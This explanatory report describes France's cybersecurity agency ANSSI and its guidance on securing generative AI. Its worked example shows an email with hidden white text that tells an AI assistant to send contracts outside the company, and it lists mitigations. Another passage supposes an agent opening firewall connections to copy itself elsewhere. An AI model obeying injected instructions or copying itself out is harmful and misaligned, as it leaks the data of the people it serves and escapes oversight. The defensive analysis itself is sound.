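# ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, and its directors on the security of AI

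## What is ANSSI, who has led it, and why does it deal with AI?

ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) is France's national cybersecurity agency. The state created it in 2009 to protect ministries, hospitals, power companies and other organisations against computer attacks, and to help them recover from successful ones. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the Prime Minister. Guillaume Poupard ran the agency from 2014 to 2022, and Vincent Strubel has run it since 2023.

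ANSSI's strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, *Au cœur d’un collectif, pour une Nation cyber-résiliente* (2025), groups the agency's missions under five verbs: defend, know, share, support and regulate. The agency detects intrusions on the most critical networks, handles incidents through a team called CERT-FR, studies attackers, writes technical guidance, certifies security products and checks that organisations follow the rules. Its missions do not include carrying out attacks or spying.

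### A defensive agency

Strubel told the defence committee of the National Assembly on 13 May 2026 that France has offensive cyber capabilities but has deliberately kept them out of ANSSI since the agency's creation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He thinks the separation keeps everyone's role clear and preserves trust, and he credits it with part of the French model's success.

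He did not spell out how the trust comes about, but it isn't hard to guess. A company that calls ANSSI after a break-in has to open its networks and logs to the agency's staff. It would presumably think twice if the same people also gathered intelligence, or had a reason to keep a newly found software flaw secret for later use. Still, this is a director's judgement of his own agency, and he offered no comparison with countries that do it differently. (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for one, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.)

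When a committee member asked whether France should put more weight on offence, Strubel answered that retaliation can't be the whole response to cyberattacks. Attackers can rebuild their servers more easily than a hospital or a sewage plant can repair the damage.

ANSSI belongs to a coordination body called the C4, where it talks to the services that spy and attack. The C4's members include the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the military cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry.

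### Poupard and Strubel

Poupard studied at the École polytechnique, an engineering school attended by many senior French officials, and took a doctorate in cryptography at the École normale supérieure. He worked at ANSSI's predecessor, the DCSSI, and then ran cybersecurity at the Ministry of Defence's procurement agency before taking over ANSSI in 2014. Two of the agency's main tools date from his tenure: a scheme, begun in 2014, for vetting private firms that carry out security audits, and SecNumCloud, a security qualification for cloud providers that also covers their exposure to foreign law. After ANSSI he joined Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the French postal group.

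Strubel, another École polytechnique engineer, has spent most of his career in or close to the agency. He joined the DCSSI in 2005, worked on a hardened operating system for government use, and rose to lead ANSSI's technical experts. He left in 2020 to run the service that operates the state's classified networks, and returned as director general in January 2023. The 2024 Olympics were the big test of his first years. He told the committee that ANSSI counted about 500 cyberattacks around the Games, while the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. The figures differ because ANSSI counts an attack once it has a target, an attacker and an effect, while other methods count every message an attacker sends. In September 2025, the agency ran a crisis exercise, REMPAR25, with nearly 1,300 organisations at once.

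### What ANSSI can order and what it can only advise

ANSSI is small for what it has to cover. Strubel put its staff at about 660, fewer than at some of its European counterparts. It can carry out around 50 audits a year, while the state and the roughly 300 "operators of vital importance", in sectors such as power, transport and telecoms, have thousands of systems between them. So ANSSI audits the most sensitive ones, such as nuclear power stations, and leaves much of the rest to private firms it has vetted.

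Incidents take up much of the staff's time. A member of the committee cited 1,366 successful attacks known to the agency in 2025. Strubel gave a rounded 1,360 a year for both 2024 and 2025, and called this a high plateau rather than an explosion. About ten reports come in each day, of which about four turn out to be real incidents. The largest single case took 2,500 working days, or twenty people for six months. Strubel acknowledged that these figures have a selection bias, since they cover only what reaches ANSSI, and that nobody can reliably count cyberattacks for a whole country.

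ANSSI cannot compel most of the economy to do anything; it publishes recommendations, which organisations can choose whether to follow. Operators of vital importance do have legal duties, but if one neglects them, ANSSI has to go through the slow process of seeking criminal penalties from a judge. Its power over ministries was also unclear. In April 2026 attackers broke into a portal of the ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents. One member of the committee said that an expert had reported two critical flaws there well beforehand, and asked whether ANSSI could force public bodies to fix such flaws by a deadline. Strubel replied that finding flaws is less of a problem than correcting them, which requires better control of the systems. He did not cite any power to impose a deadline.

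In the summer of 2026, attackers stole tax data on at least 678,000 people and businesses. ANSSI's *Cyberattaques*, a notice of 7 September 2026, announced an operation called REACTIV, under which the agency can make ministries take immediate measures, within set deadlines, to protect citizens' data. The agency also runs all technical communication when an attack of this kind hits the state.

The larger change is still to come under NIS 2, a European Union directive that sets security duties for organisations in eighteen sectors and that each member state has to write into national law. Strubel estimates that it would put about 20,000 entities in France under ANSSI's supervision. The agency would no longer depend on criminal courts, because an independent commission could impose administrative penalties. Loupia (2026) reported in *Projet de loi NIS 2*, on the day of the Assembly's vote, that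 ANSSI could also oblige a hospital or a telecoms operator to tell its customers about an attack, or could announce the attack itself.

France's National Assembly has adopted the bill more than two years behind the European timetable, according to Olivier (2026), in *Cyberattaques à répétition*. The bill had its first reading in the Senate two years before it reached the Assembly floor on 9 November 2026, as Lecourrier.vn's *Cybersécurité* (2026) recounts. An earlier date in October fell through, which Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, attributes as much to a disagreement over encryption as to a crowded agenda. Before the bill can become law, the two chambers normally have to agree on one text and the President has to promulgate it. There was no sign of either step by early December 2026, so the new penalties are not yet in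 force. Even once the bill is law, organisations would have time to adapt, as Musset (2026), in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, gives the end of 2028 as the target for compliance.

ANSSI's role in AI is mostly advisory. Regulated operators that install an AI system must secure it like the rest of their network, but ANSSI is not France's AI regulator. In its strategic plan, ANSSI commits only to supporting the market surveillance authorities under the EU's AI Act and helping them assess high-risk systems.

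### The Ariane reform

On 30 April 2026, shortly after the ANTS break-in, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a new national authority for digital technology and AI. The vice-chair of the defence committee described its job as imposing security rules on every ministry. That sounded a lot like ANSSI's job, and some read the reform as a disavowal of the agency, according to *Cybersécurité de l’État* (2026), an INCYBER NEWS opinion piece defending ANSSI.

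On the morning of Strubel's hearing, a press article described great tension between ANSSI and the Prime Minister, according to a committee member's summary. Unnamed sources complained that the agency no longer did its job, had become too administrative and rarely inspected anyone. Strubel flatly denied any tension. If there were any, he said, the state would soon settle it by replacing the director general, which was not on the agenda as far as he knew. He thought the article had misunderstood the reform, which was about who steers the state's IT, made up of thousands of applications built in many different ways. He said ANSSI would go on setting the security requirements and checking that they were met.

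A director in his position could hardly have said anything else about the tension, so his denial is weak evidence either way. His account of the reform fits well with what the government did next. LCP's *Cybersécurité* reports that in August, after the tax data theft, Lecornu wrote that "few ministries are at the required level". His complaint was about the ministries, and his remedy was a new front-line team of ANSSI staff. On 19 November he presented a wider plan, which requires ministries to set money aside for security alone. He explained that for years they had tended to choose spending on new applications over spending on protection, according to the transcript in info.gouv.fr's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The minimum budgets start in 2027, and the plan also includes 200 million euros for AI, according to Boero's *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (2026).

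The decree on the new authority followed on 26 November. From 1 January 2027 the state's digital directorate, Dinum, becomes the "reference authority for artificial intelligence and digital technology of the State", or Ariane. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026) explains that the real new power is the director's ability to draw up a list of shared digital tools that ministries must use, rather than a power to regulate AI. A ministry can be exempted only for a limited time, and only if it submits a reasoned request arguing that the shared tool fails its requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. Ariane also writes the state's technical doctrine, which has to include ANSSI's security requirements. That is roughly the division of labour Strubel described in May. How well it works will depend on the list of compulsory tools, which did not exist yet when the decree came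 out.

### Where AI comes in

ANSSI came to AI from ordinary computer security, and it shows in how the agency divides up the subject. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, its overview page, has three categories:

- **The cybersecurity of AI.** AI systems have weaknesses like any other software, plus some of their own. For example, an attacker who can alter part of the training data can make the finished model misbehave (this is called poisoning).
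- **Cybersecurity through AI.** Defenders can use AI too, for instance in a sensor that watches a network for signs of intrusion.
- **Cybersecurity in the face of AI.** Attackers can use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster. Strubel told the committee that he expects many more incidents for this reason, though he sees an acceleration of existing trends and not a complete break.

The agency's stated aim is for AI to help defenders more than attackers. AI has also become a larger subject in its own right. ANSSI (2026) named AI, together with quantum computing, as a focus of extensive work in its review of 2025. By 4 December 2026, ANSSI had also published an opinion on recent AI advances in mathematics and what they mean for cryptography. This opinion doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because a mathematical result that weakens an encryption method weakens it for everyone,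 whether or not any attacker has used an AI system.

ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* formally defines the first category, the cybersecurity of an AI system, as the study of the system's vulnerabilities and of the measures against them, with the aim of guaranteeing confidentiality (outsiders can't read what they shouldn't), integrity (they can't alter it) and availability (they can't make it unavailable) in the face of an attacker. This is the standard definition for any computer system. For ANSSI, an AI system differs from other systems because at least one of its components contains a model produced by statistical learning from data.

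An AI system's vulnerabilities can sit in single components, in the way they fit together, or in the system's connections to the rest of an organisation's network, so looking at the model alone isn't enough. Training is also part of the supply chain, so if someone has corrupted the training data, the system in daily use is corrupted as well. ANSSI lists the access an attacker might have, from limited use of a programming interface to full control of the hardware, and how much they might know about the model's architecture, from a rough idea to everything.

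ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity depends on there being an attacker. Where there is none, the agency speaks of "safety", which covers wrong answers, poor performance and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). It makes an exception for faults that no attacker caused but that one could exploit. For example, a model that sorts documents by sensitivity might label a secret one as harmless, so that it gets too little protection. A coding assistant might write vulnerable code that ends up in a live application. A system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules might write rules that are too lax and let an intruder in.

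This definition does not cover ethics. A recruitment model that rejects women for no good reason counts as secure as long as nobody has tampered with it. The definition also has no obvious place for a model that pursues its own aims. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions with little human approval) has permission to change firewall settings, and opens a connection because it is trying to copy itself to another machine. ANSSI's scheme has one category for intentionally malicious action by an attacker and another for faults with no malice and no attacker. The agent's behaviour fits neither well, because it is not an innocent fault and no outsider is involved. Counting the model itself as the attacker would be a stretch, since the definition describes attackers throughout by their access to the model and their knowledge of it.

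There is a reasonable case for drawing the line where ANSSI does. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties its engineers know how to test, an agency of 660 people can't take on every problem with AI, and France has set up a separate institute, INESIA, of which ANSSI is a member, to evaluate AI models more broadly. The firewall example also shows that this line leaves out less than it seems to, because the same remedy often works whether a model is careless or scheming. Requiring a person to approve each new rule before it takes effect can stop a bad rule from either kind of model, provided the person notices what is wrong with it.

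## What does ANSSI tell organisations that use generative AI to do?

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) is ANSSI's main guide for organisations that build or use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. Its 35 recommendations include human approval for risky actions. Beyond the security any business application needs, ANSSI wants organisations to assume that the model can leak whatever it has learned, and not to let it do anything important by itself. The French original, dated 29 April 2024, takes precedence over the English translation, which ANSSI published that September.

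The guide covers four uses: summarising documents, finding information or generating text from a collection of documents, answering questions as a chatbot, and writing source code. ANSSI again leaves out ethics and the quality of a model's answers. It also leaves out personal data. The guide barely covers AI agents, but it does cover plugins that connect a model to other software.

### Phases and attacks

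ANSSI divides the life of an AI system into three phases. During training, the model learns from selected data. During deployment, the organisation tests the model and builds it into its own systems. In production, people use it. Retraining the model starts the cycle again. An organisation might rent a public cloud for training and run the finished model on its own servers, or buy the whole system from a supplier. ANSSI therefore wants the organisation to carry out a risk analysis before training starts and use it to settle who is responsible for what.

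The guide's three classes of attack come from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. In a manipulation attack, someone sends malicious queries to a system in production to make it give a harmful answer, take a dangerous action or stop working. An infection attack happens during training, when the attacker alters the data or plants a backdoor that a particular query later triggers. An exfiltration attack steals information from the system in production, such as training data, other users' queries or the model's parameters. Stolen parameters also help the attacker prepare other attacks.

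Seventeen of the recommendations apply to every phase and twelve to only one. The other six deal with AI-written code, services open to the public and tools that a third party runs. Many are ordinary good practice, such as dedicated administrator accounts and security audits before launch. Most of the stricter ones are there for reasons specific to AI.

### Keeping data in

ANSSI advises organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model could get at its training data. Models sometimes produce text close to what they trained on, and an LLM can't restrict parts of its training data to certain users, as a database can with records, because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. ANSSI therefore recommends treating a model as being as sensitive as its training data (R7) and making sure its users have the right to see that data (R18).

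For example, a company that trains a chatbot for all staff on its personnel files has in effect opened those files to all staff. It would do better to leave them out of training and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a separate database when someone asks a question, because access rights can apply there (R8). The company could also anonymise the files, but ANSSI warns that attackers can sometimes identify people by combining sources. It has to reconsider who could see the training data each time it retrains the chatbot, because the new data may include what users have typed in.

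ANSSI recommends that organisations hosting an AI system in a public cloud use a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification if the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the business or the users aren't trusted (R14). This limits them to models that a qualified provider offers or that they can install there themselves.

ANSSI's bluntest advice is that staff should never put sensitive data, including contracts, personal data and passwords, into public services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or DeepL (R34). The agency considers sending a document to one of these services equivalent to storing it on the provider's servers. Customers have to trust the provider to keep their data separate from other clients' data, and in 2024 most services used what people typed in to improve their models. Business subscriptions now commonly rule this out, but customers have to trust the provider on that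 too.

### Checking what comes in

Few organisations build everything themselves, so ANSSI wants them to list and assess the outside software libraries and data sources they use (R3, R4). It also wants them to check that nobody has altered the training data or the model's files (R19, R20).

One strict rule in this group takes little effort to follow. ANSSI wants organisations to forbid model file formats that can carry program code as well as numbers, such as pickle, because just opening a downloaded model in one of these formats can run an attacker's code. It wants them to use formats like safetensors instead, which keep the model's parameters strictly separate from executable code (R6).

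### Limiting what the system can do

Because LLMs can give different answers to the same question, some of them false, ANSSI says an AI system must not be able to carry out critical actions automatically (R9). Its examples include making bank transfers, publishing content, creating accounts with special privileges, and anything that could physically affect people. For systems that read material from outside, such as web pages or email, it strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions of any kind (R27). Staff should also have a way to do their work without the AI system, in case it fails or its answers stop making sense (R15).

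ANSSI says AI-written code should not run automatically in the development environment, or enter the code repository without a check (R30). It also strongly recommends against using AI to write whole blocks of code, such as a complete function or script, for modules that handle cryptography, access rights or sensitive data (R31). A flaw in one of these modules can expose the rest of the system, and AI tools may write code with security holes or, if an attacker has compromised the model, a backdoor.

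### A worked example: the email with hidden instructions

Suppose a manufacturer gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches internal documents and can send messages. An outsider emails the purchasing manager a routine-looking quote. The email ends with a paragraph in white text on a white background, containing instructions to send the latest supplier contracts to an outside address. The manager doesn't see it. The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail.

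In an indirect prompt injection like this one, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The attack works because the model receives the manager's request and the emails as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. If nothing blocks it, the assistant finds the contracts, which the manager is allowed to read, and sends them off. The attacker needs neither a password nor a conventional software flaw.

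In 2024 ANSSI wrote only a short passage about this technique, but several of its recommendations limit the damage. ANSSI did not estimate how much they would reduce usefulness, though the main drawbacks are easy to foresee.

| Recommendation | Effect on this attack | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs and outputs (R25) | May catch the hidden paragraph, or the contracts on their way out | False alarms, since ordinary business email is full of instructions too |
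| Respect access rights (R8, R35) | Keeps payroll files safe, but not the contracts, which the manager may read | Small, apart from regular reviews of who can see what |
| Control connections to other systems (R26) | Stops the assistant from sending the contracts to an unknown website, but not through the company's own mail server | The assistant can't browse the web freely |
| Limit automatic actions after outside input (R27) | The assistant can only draft the message, and the manager has to send it | A human check on every message |
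| Require a human for critical actions (R9) | Stops a variant of the attack that asks for a payment | Slower payments |
| Log everything, including what reaches the model (R29) | Lets investigators find the email and see what leaked | The logs are themselves sensitive, and personal data rules apply |
| Plan for work without AI (R15) | Lets the company switch the assistant off at once | Staff have to stay in practice |

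R27 provides most of the protection here, because a manager who reads the draft will wonder why it is addressed to a stranger. But if she approves forty drafts a day, she may stop reading them. The company could ask for approval only when a message goes to a new outside address. That would be far less tiring, but it would also bring back some of the automatic actions that ANSSI wants to avoid.

Filters are a weaker defence. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the German cybersecurity agency BSI recommends filtering among other measures, which make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity.

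LeMagIT's *Le tiercé létal de l'IA agentique* explains that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. The title refers to the "lethal trifecta", a common name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The manufacturer's assistant has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft, but it would also make the assistant much less useful.

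### How the advice holds up in 2026

Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity hub near Paris, brought together specialists from BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault, Airbus's defence business and others to turn ANSSI's recommendations into concrete measures. The resulting *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) includes fallback measures for organisations that can't comply in full, so it is good evidence of which recommendations are hard to follow.

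ANSSI wants training, deployment and production kept in separate environments (R12), which may mean separate machines. All the Campus Cyber contributors had trouble getting access to GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and judged that the cost made separate machines impossible within a corporate group. They had similar trouble with physically separate storage and suggest separating it logically instead. Smaller companies are unlikely to manage physical separation either. Campus Cyber also softens the SecNumCloud recommendation to "if possible", with a mix of clouds as the fallback.

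The contributors also call the measures against side-channel attacks (R17) complex and costly. In one such attack, an eavesdropper guesses the words of a chatbot's encrypted answer from the size of each piece as it arrives. Sending the pieces in groups or adding random length to them makes this harder.

Campus Cyber notes that its implementation guide does not cover agents. The same working group covers them in Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), which has sections on attacks against agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. But a company that follows only the implementation guide gets little help with agents, the systems to which R9 is hardest to apply.

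That strain is considerable. According to Cybersecurity Insiders' *Rapport sur les risques et la maturité face à l'IA* (2026), agents now change records, create accounts and deploy code before a human has checked anything. The consultancy Wavestone, which contributed to the Campus Cyber guide, reports in *Agentic AI* that some clients have specialised agents for customer relations, data analysis or supervising infrastructure. Consultancies and security vendors have an interest in making the change sound dramatic, and neither source shows how many of these actions ANSSI would call critical. Still, creating accounts and deploying code are very similar to ANSSI's own examples of critical actions.

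Many organisations also fail to keep staff away from unapproved chatbots. Microsoft, which sells security products, reports that 69% of security heads see unauthorised AI tools in use. Such use makes R34 hard to enforce, though the figure doesn't prove that sensitive data goes into the tools. Campus Cyber recommends blocking the public services and offering staff a similar model in-house. The in-house model probably matters more, since an employee with a phone can get around a company firewall.

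The rules on code are the most outdated. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. The figure does not show who wrote the critical modules, but people probably did not write all of them. Modern coding agents work by writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again. R30 forbids this in the ordinary development environment.

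Part of ANSSI's case for R31 has weakened, because the Stanford research it cites on flaws in AI-written code dates from 2022 and models have improved greatly since. Its other concern, that someone may have tampered with the model, applies however good models get. Campus Cyber's answer is an "AI licence". Developers get it only after training, and the head of security withholds it from those on critical projects. Campus Cyber also sensibly advises against letting the same model write and review code, since a compromised model might well approve its own backdoor.

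The attacks still work, which gives supporters of strict limits a good reply to the charge that practice has moved on. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argues for restricting agents' access rights in Archimag's *Lê Nguyên Hoang : "Il faut restreindre les droits d'accès des agents IA"* (2026). Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that several cybersecurity agencies have advised organisations to use agents ideally only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

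This reply is strong for R27, where an attacker can write directly to the system, but weaker for an agent that works only with a company's own trusted files. The rules on training data, file formats, logs and working without AI remain sound in either case because they don't depend on how capable or well-behaved the model is.

### What ANSSI has added since 2024

ANSSI has added to the guide without rewriting it. CERT-FR (2026), the agency's incident team, still pointed readers to it in February 2026, and at the end of August the guide's page on ANSSI's website showed the original date.

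The first major addition was a paper on "zero trust", the principle that no user or component should be trusted merely for being inside the network. ANSSI's page on *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) credits the paper jointly to ANSSI and Germany's BSI, and ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates it to 11 August 2025. The paper is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", and its advice is voluntary. Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment), monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness.

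The two agencies kept human supervision for critical decisions, but these principles rely less on one person, who may be tired, to notice a bad request. In the email example, the company could run the part of the assistant that reads mail in a sandbox from which it can't send anything. Sandboxing may also get around the problem with R30, because a coding agent could run its code where it can do little harm.

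The next addition, guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI, helps with R3 and R4. An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software, so that when someone finds a flaw in one of them, the owner can check whether they have it. On 12 May 2026 the G7's cybersecurity working group, of which ANSSI is a member, published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI systems, in seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) credits the Italian and German agencies with leading the negotiations. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends the new elements to supplement those for ordinary software.

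A buyer can now ask a supplier for a standard list of components instead of piecing one together. Suppliers don't have to provide it, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests the list could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The list can't show whether someone has poisoned a component.

ANSSI began its advice on agents with a ban. MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026) recounts that a CERT-FR bulletin of 13 April 2026 said organisations must not use autonomous personal assistants on workstations. The ban covers Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but CERT-FR did not name Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The ban applies to the products "as they stand", until they are stable and proven, so MacSouverain is right to call it an opinion given at a particular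 date and not a permanent prohibition. It is still stricter than the 2024 guide, which would have let a company use such an assistant if it tightly limited what the assistant did automatically.

ANSSI also advises on securing agents, so it evidently expects organisations to deploy them. It published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* on 30 October 2026, in a series of short guides mainly for security professionals. On 17 November it published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide to systems that draw on outside information, like the manufacturer's assistant. The guide covers the risks in how such a system selects, accesses and uses its sources. According to ANSSI, attackers are already using some of the published attacks on these systems.

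## What does ANSSI do in INESIA and in joint work on AI risk?

ANSSI's guides are about using AI systems securely. The job of INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, is to find out what the models themselves can do, and how reliably. ANSSI is one of INESIA's four members, but it is hard to tell how much of the institute's work it does. Its role is much clearer in two projects it led for the Paris AI summit of February 2025: a risk analysis that 19 foreign bodies co-signed, and a crisis exercise with about 200 professionals.

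### How INESIA is set up

Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, just before the summit. The SGDSN, ANSSI's parent body, steers it with the Directorate General for Enterprise, which handles industrial policy at the economy ministry. Its members are ANSSI; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a state unit of experts on digital regulation (LNE, 2025).

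According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality, and its launch created no new entity. It therefore can't hire anyone or sign a contract with an AI company in its own name. ANSSI isn't a separate legal person either, so this needn't be a weakness, but ANSSI's staff answer to one director general, while INESIA draws on four bodies that all have other work. Using existing bodies let INESIA start quickly, because the four had already been working together on these topics for more than a year, and Inria had older agreements with each of the others.

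LNE lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. It doesn't assign them to particular members, so ANSSI's share is partly guesswork. LNE has more than 15 years of experience measuring AI and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Inria brings research, and PEReN knows what regulators need. ANSSI is the obvious member to work on securing advanced models and testing whether they could help an attacker.

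The money comes at least partly from France 2030, a state investment programme. France 2030 also funds a 13.5 million euro research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI, which Inria launched in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That sum is for Inria's programme and is not INESIA's budget.

On 7 December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that France's "national monitoring institute", which must be INESIA, had published its first work that day. That was 22 months after INESIA's launch. The article describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models, and as trying to gain influence through its expertise in AI security instead.

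The government's strategy paper, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents INESIA as a way to create trust in AI. However, one of the bodies steering INESIA, the Directorate General for Enterprise, is also supposed to help French companies succeed, including Mistral, which builds large AI models. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a Mistral model, the directorate would have a reason to prefer a quiet announcement. But ANSSI and LNE routinely assess other people's products, and their reputations would suffer if they softened a result. A commitment to publish all results, except details that attackers could use, would help.

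INESIA is also France's contribution to an international network of AI safety institutes. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) links INESIA's creation to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which France and other governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety. At the launch, LNE, a metrology laboratory and member of INESIA, counted ten institutes in the network, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

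### The joint risk analysis

ANSSI does most of its own international work on AI with other cybersecurity agencies. The widest example is *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*), which ANSSI presented on 7 February 2025, although its English overview page gives a date a year too early. ANSSI led the work, with contributions from the other three members of INESIA, the data protection authority CNIL, and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The document doesn't carry INESIA's name.

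The 19 foreign signatories come from 18 countries, because the Netherlands signed through both its cybersecurity centre and its intelligence service. The other countries include Germany, Britain, Canada, India, South Korea and Singapore. No American agency signed, though the analysis builds on guidelines for secure AI development that the American agency CISA and Britain's NCSC published in 2023. Signing committed the agencies to little, as the text is explicitly meant only to contribute to discussion.

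ANSSI consulted public and private organisations with experience of AI. It and its partners give an overview of the risks instead of an exhaustive list of vulnerabilities. They look at the whole AI system, starting with its supply chain, which has three parts: computing power, data, and models with the software they depend on. Each part may come from a different company, and some companies are much better at security than others.

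They then sort the attacks specific to AI into poisoning, extraction and evasion, which largely match the 2024 guide's infection, exfiltration and manipulation. In an evasion attack, someone misleads a system by altering its input, without tampering with the system itself. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release, gives the example of a fraudster who changes the details of a bank transfer so that an AI system doesn't flag it.

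The analysis describes five main risk scenarios:

- **Attackers break into the hosting or administration infrastructure.** They can do this through ordinary technical, organisational or human weaknesses. ANSSI and its partners consider this route especially plausible and critical.
- **Attackers come in through a supplier.** For example, they compromise an open-source software library that many AI systems use.
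- **Attackers move between connected systems.** Indirect prompt injection belongs here. The danger is greater when the AI system is connected to industrial equipment.
- **People and organisations lose control.** Staff trust automation too much, or use public AI tools without approval. In the long run, an organisation may depend on AI so heavily that people could no longer take over if it failed.
- **The system gives wrong answers because someone poisoned its training data.** This takes real effort, partly because developers already use methods that make models more resistant. It could still be very dangerous in a system that classifies medical images, for instance.

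In the press release, ANSSI judged that classic cyberattacks were still the most credible threat to AI systems, and that attacks specific to AI would remain less credible in the near future. It gave no probabilities. The judgement was sensible for poisoning, which takes a lot of preparation. It has held up less well for indirect prompt injection, which takes far less work and gives attackers more to exploit now that companies connect agents to their mail, files and software.

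ANSSI also points out in the press release that when an AI system behaves oddly, the root cause is often hard to find, so investigators may not be able to establish quickly whether an attacker was responsible. It concludes that organisations have to design their systems to cope if an AI component is unavailable for a long time, or if they can't trust it and a quick analysis can't resolve the doubt. Administrators can usually fix an ordinary server by wiping it and restoring a clean copy, but restoring a model doesn't help if the fault was already in the training data.

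Most of the advice to organisations overlaps with the 2024 guide, but the checklist adds some questions a purchasing department might ask. Are the suppliers financially healthy? Does the contract let the customer get its data back, and would the transfer be technically feasible in the time available?

ANSSI and the other signatories urge governments to fund research on attacks against AI and to develop security evaluations and certification based on common standards. They also ask for closer coordination between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, so that each side knows what it is responsible for. France is well placed to do this because ANSSI is part of INESIA, the country's AI institute, and the SGDSN oversees both. However, this structure doesn't by itself settle how responsibilities are divided within INESIA.

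### The crisis exercise

ANSSI used the risk analysis to write the scenario for a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. It ran the exercise because it thought AI specialists and security specialists didn't work together enough. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), a review of the day, counts 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, 70 companies, and 50 facilitators and observers.

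This was a tabletop exercise, so participants discussed an attack and nobody attacked a real system. ANSSI mixed the specialists across several crisis rooms. In each one, an expert in crisis management and an expert in the security of AI released the story bit by bit and asked what the group would do next. The story had two parts:

1. Opportunistic attackers exploit a critical flaw in an open-source AI model for office work, and data leaks through a company's AI assistant.
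2. A state attacker compromises a critical AI control system at an airport by poisoning its video surveillance data.

Part one is the more useful rehearsal for most companies. Its attackers need only a known flaw in a widely used component, which is close to the classic attacks ANSSI finds most credible. ANSSI considers attacks like the one on the airport very complex to carry out, which is presumably why it made the attacker a state.

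The first part also shows why an AI incident can be hard to handle. Suppose a company learns that its assistant's model has a critical flaw. Ordinary software could be patched, but fixing a model may involve retraining it, which can be too expensive to do quickly. Participants suggested temporarily switching to another model or making a targeted adjustment to the model's parameters. The company also has to work out which data the assistant could reach and what it has already disclosed, which is only possible if somebody recorded this beforehand. Participants' answers on detection, published by ANSSI in an annex, called for continuous monitoring of data flows, the model's access rights and its past outputs.

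Participants also wanted public security alerts written so that data scientists, who often build and deploy the models, can act on them. They noted that little information about flaws in AI models was being shared. Suppliers have a duty to protect their customers, but participants thought customers must also check what they buy, especially open-source models. Most small companies could not examine a model in any depth, so they would have to rely on someone else's evaluation.

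Participants proposed storing a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, so that investigators can study it after an incident. These records can be useful, but the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They should supplement logs of what the system did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent.

The exercise produced no measurements, and ANSSI notes that the recommendations are not binding on the participants or the organisers. The exercise's most practical product is a free kit in English that any organisation can use to run it. The kit contains the scenario, the questions and instructions for facilitators.

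Strubel said the summit had shown that the two groups need to work together to assess risks and opportunities, "far from the merchants of fear and the merchants of dreams". Discussion can help with that assessment, but eventually someone also has to test the models.

### Can France test the strongest American models?

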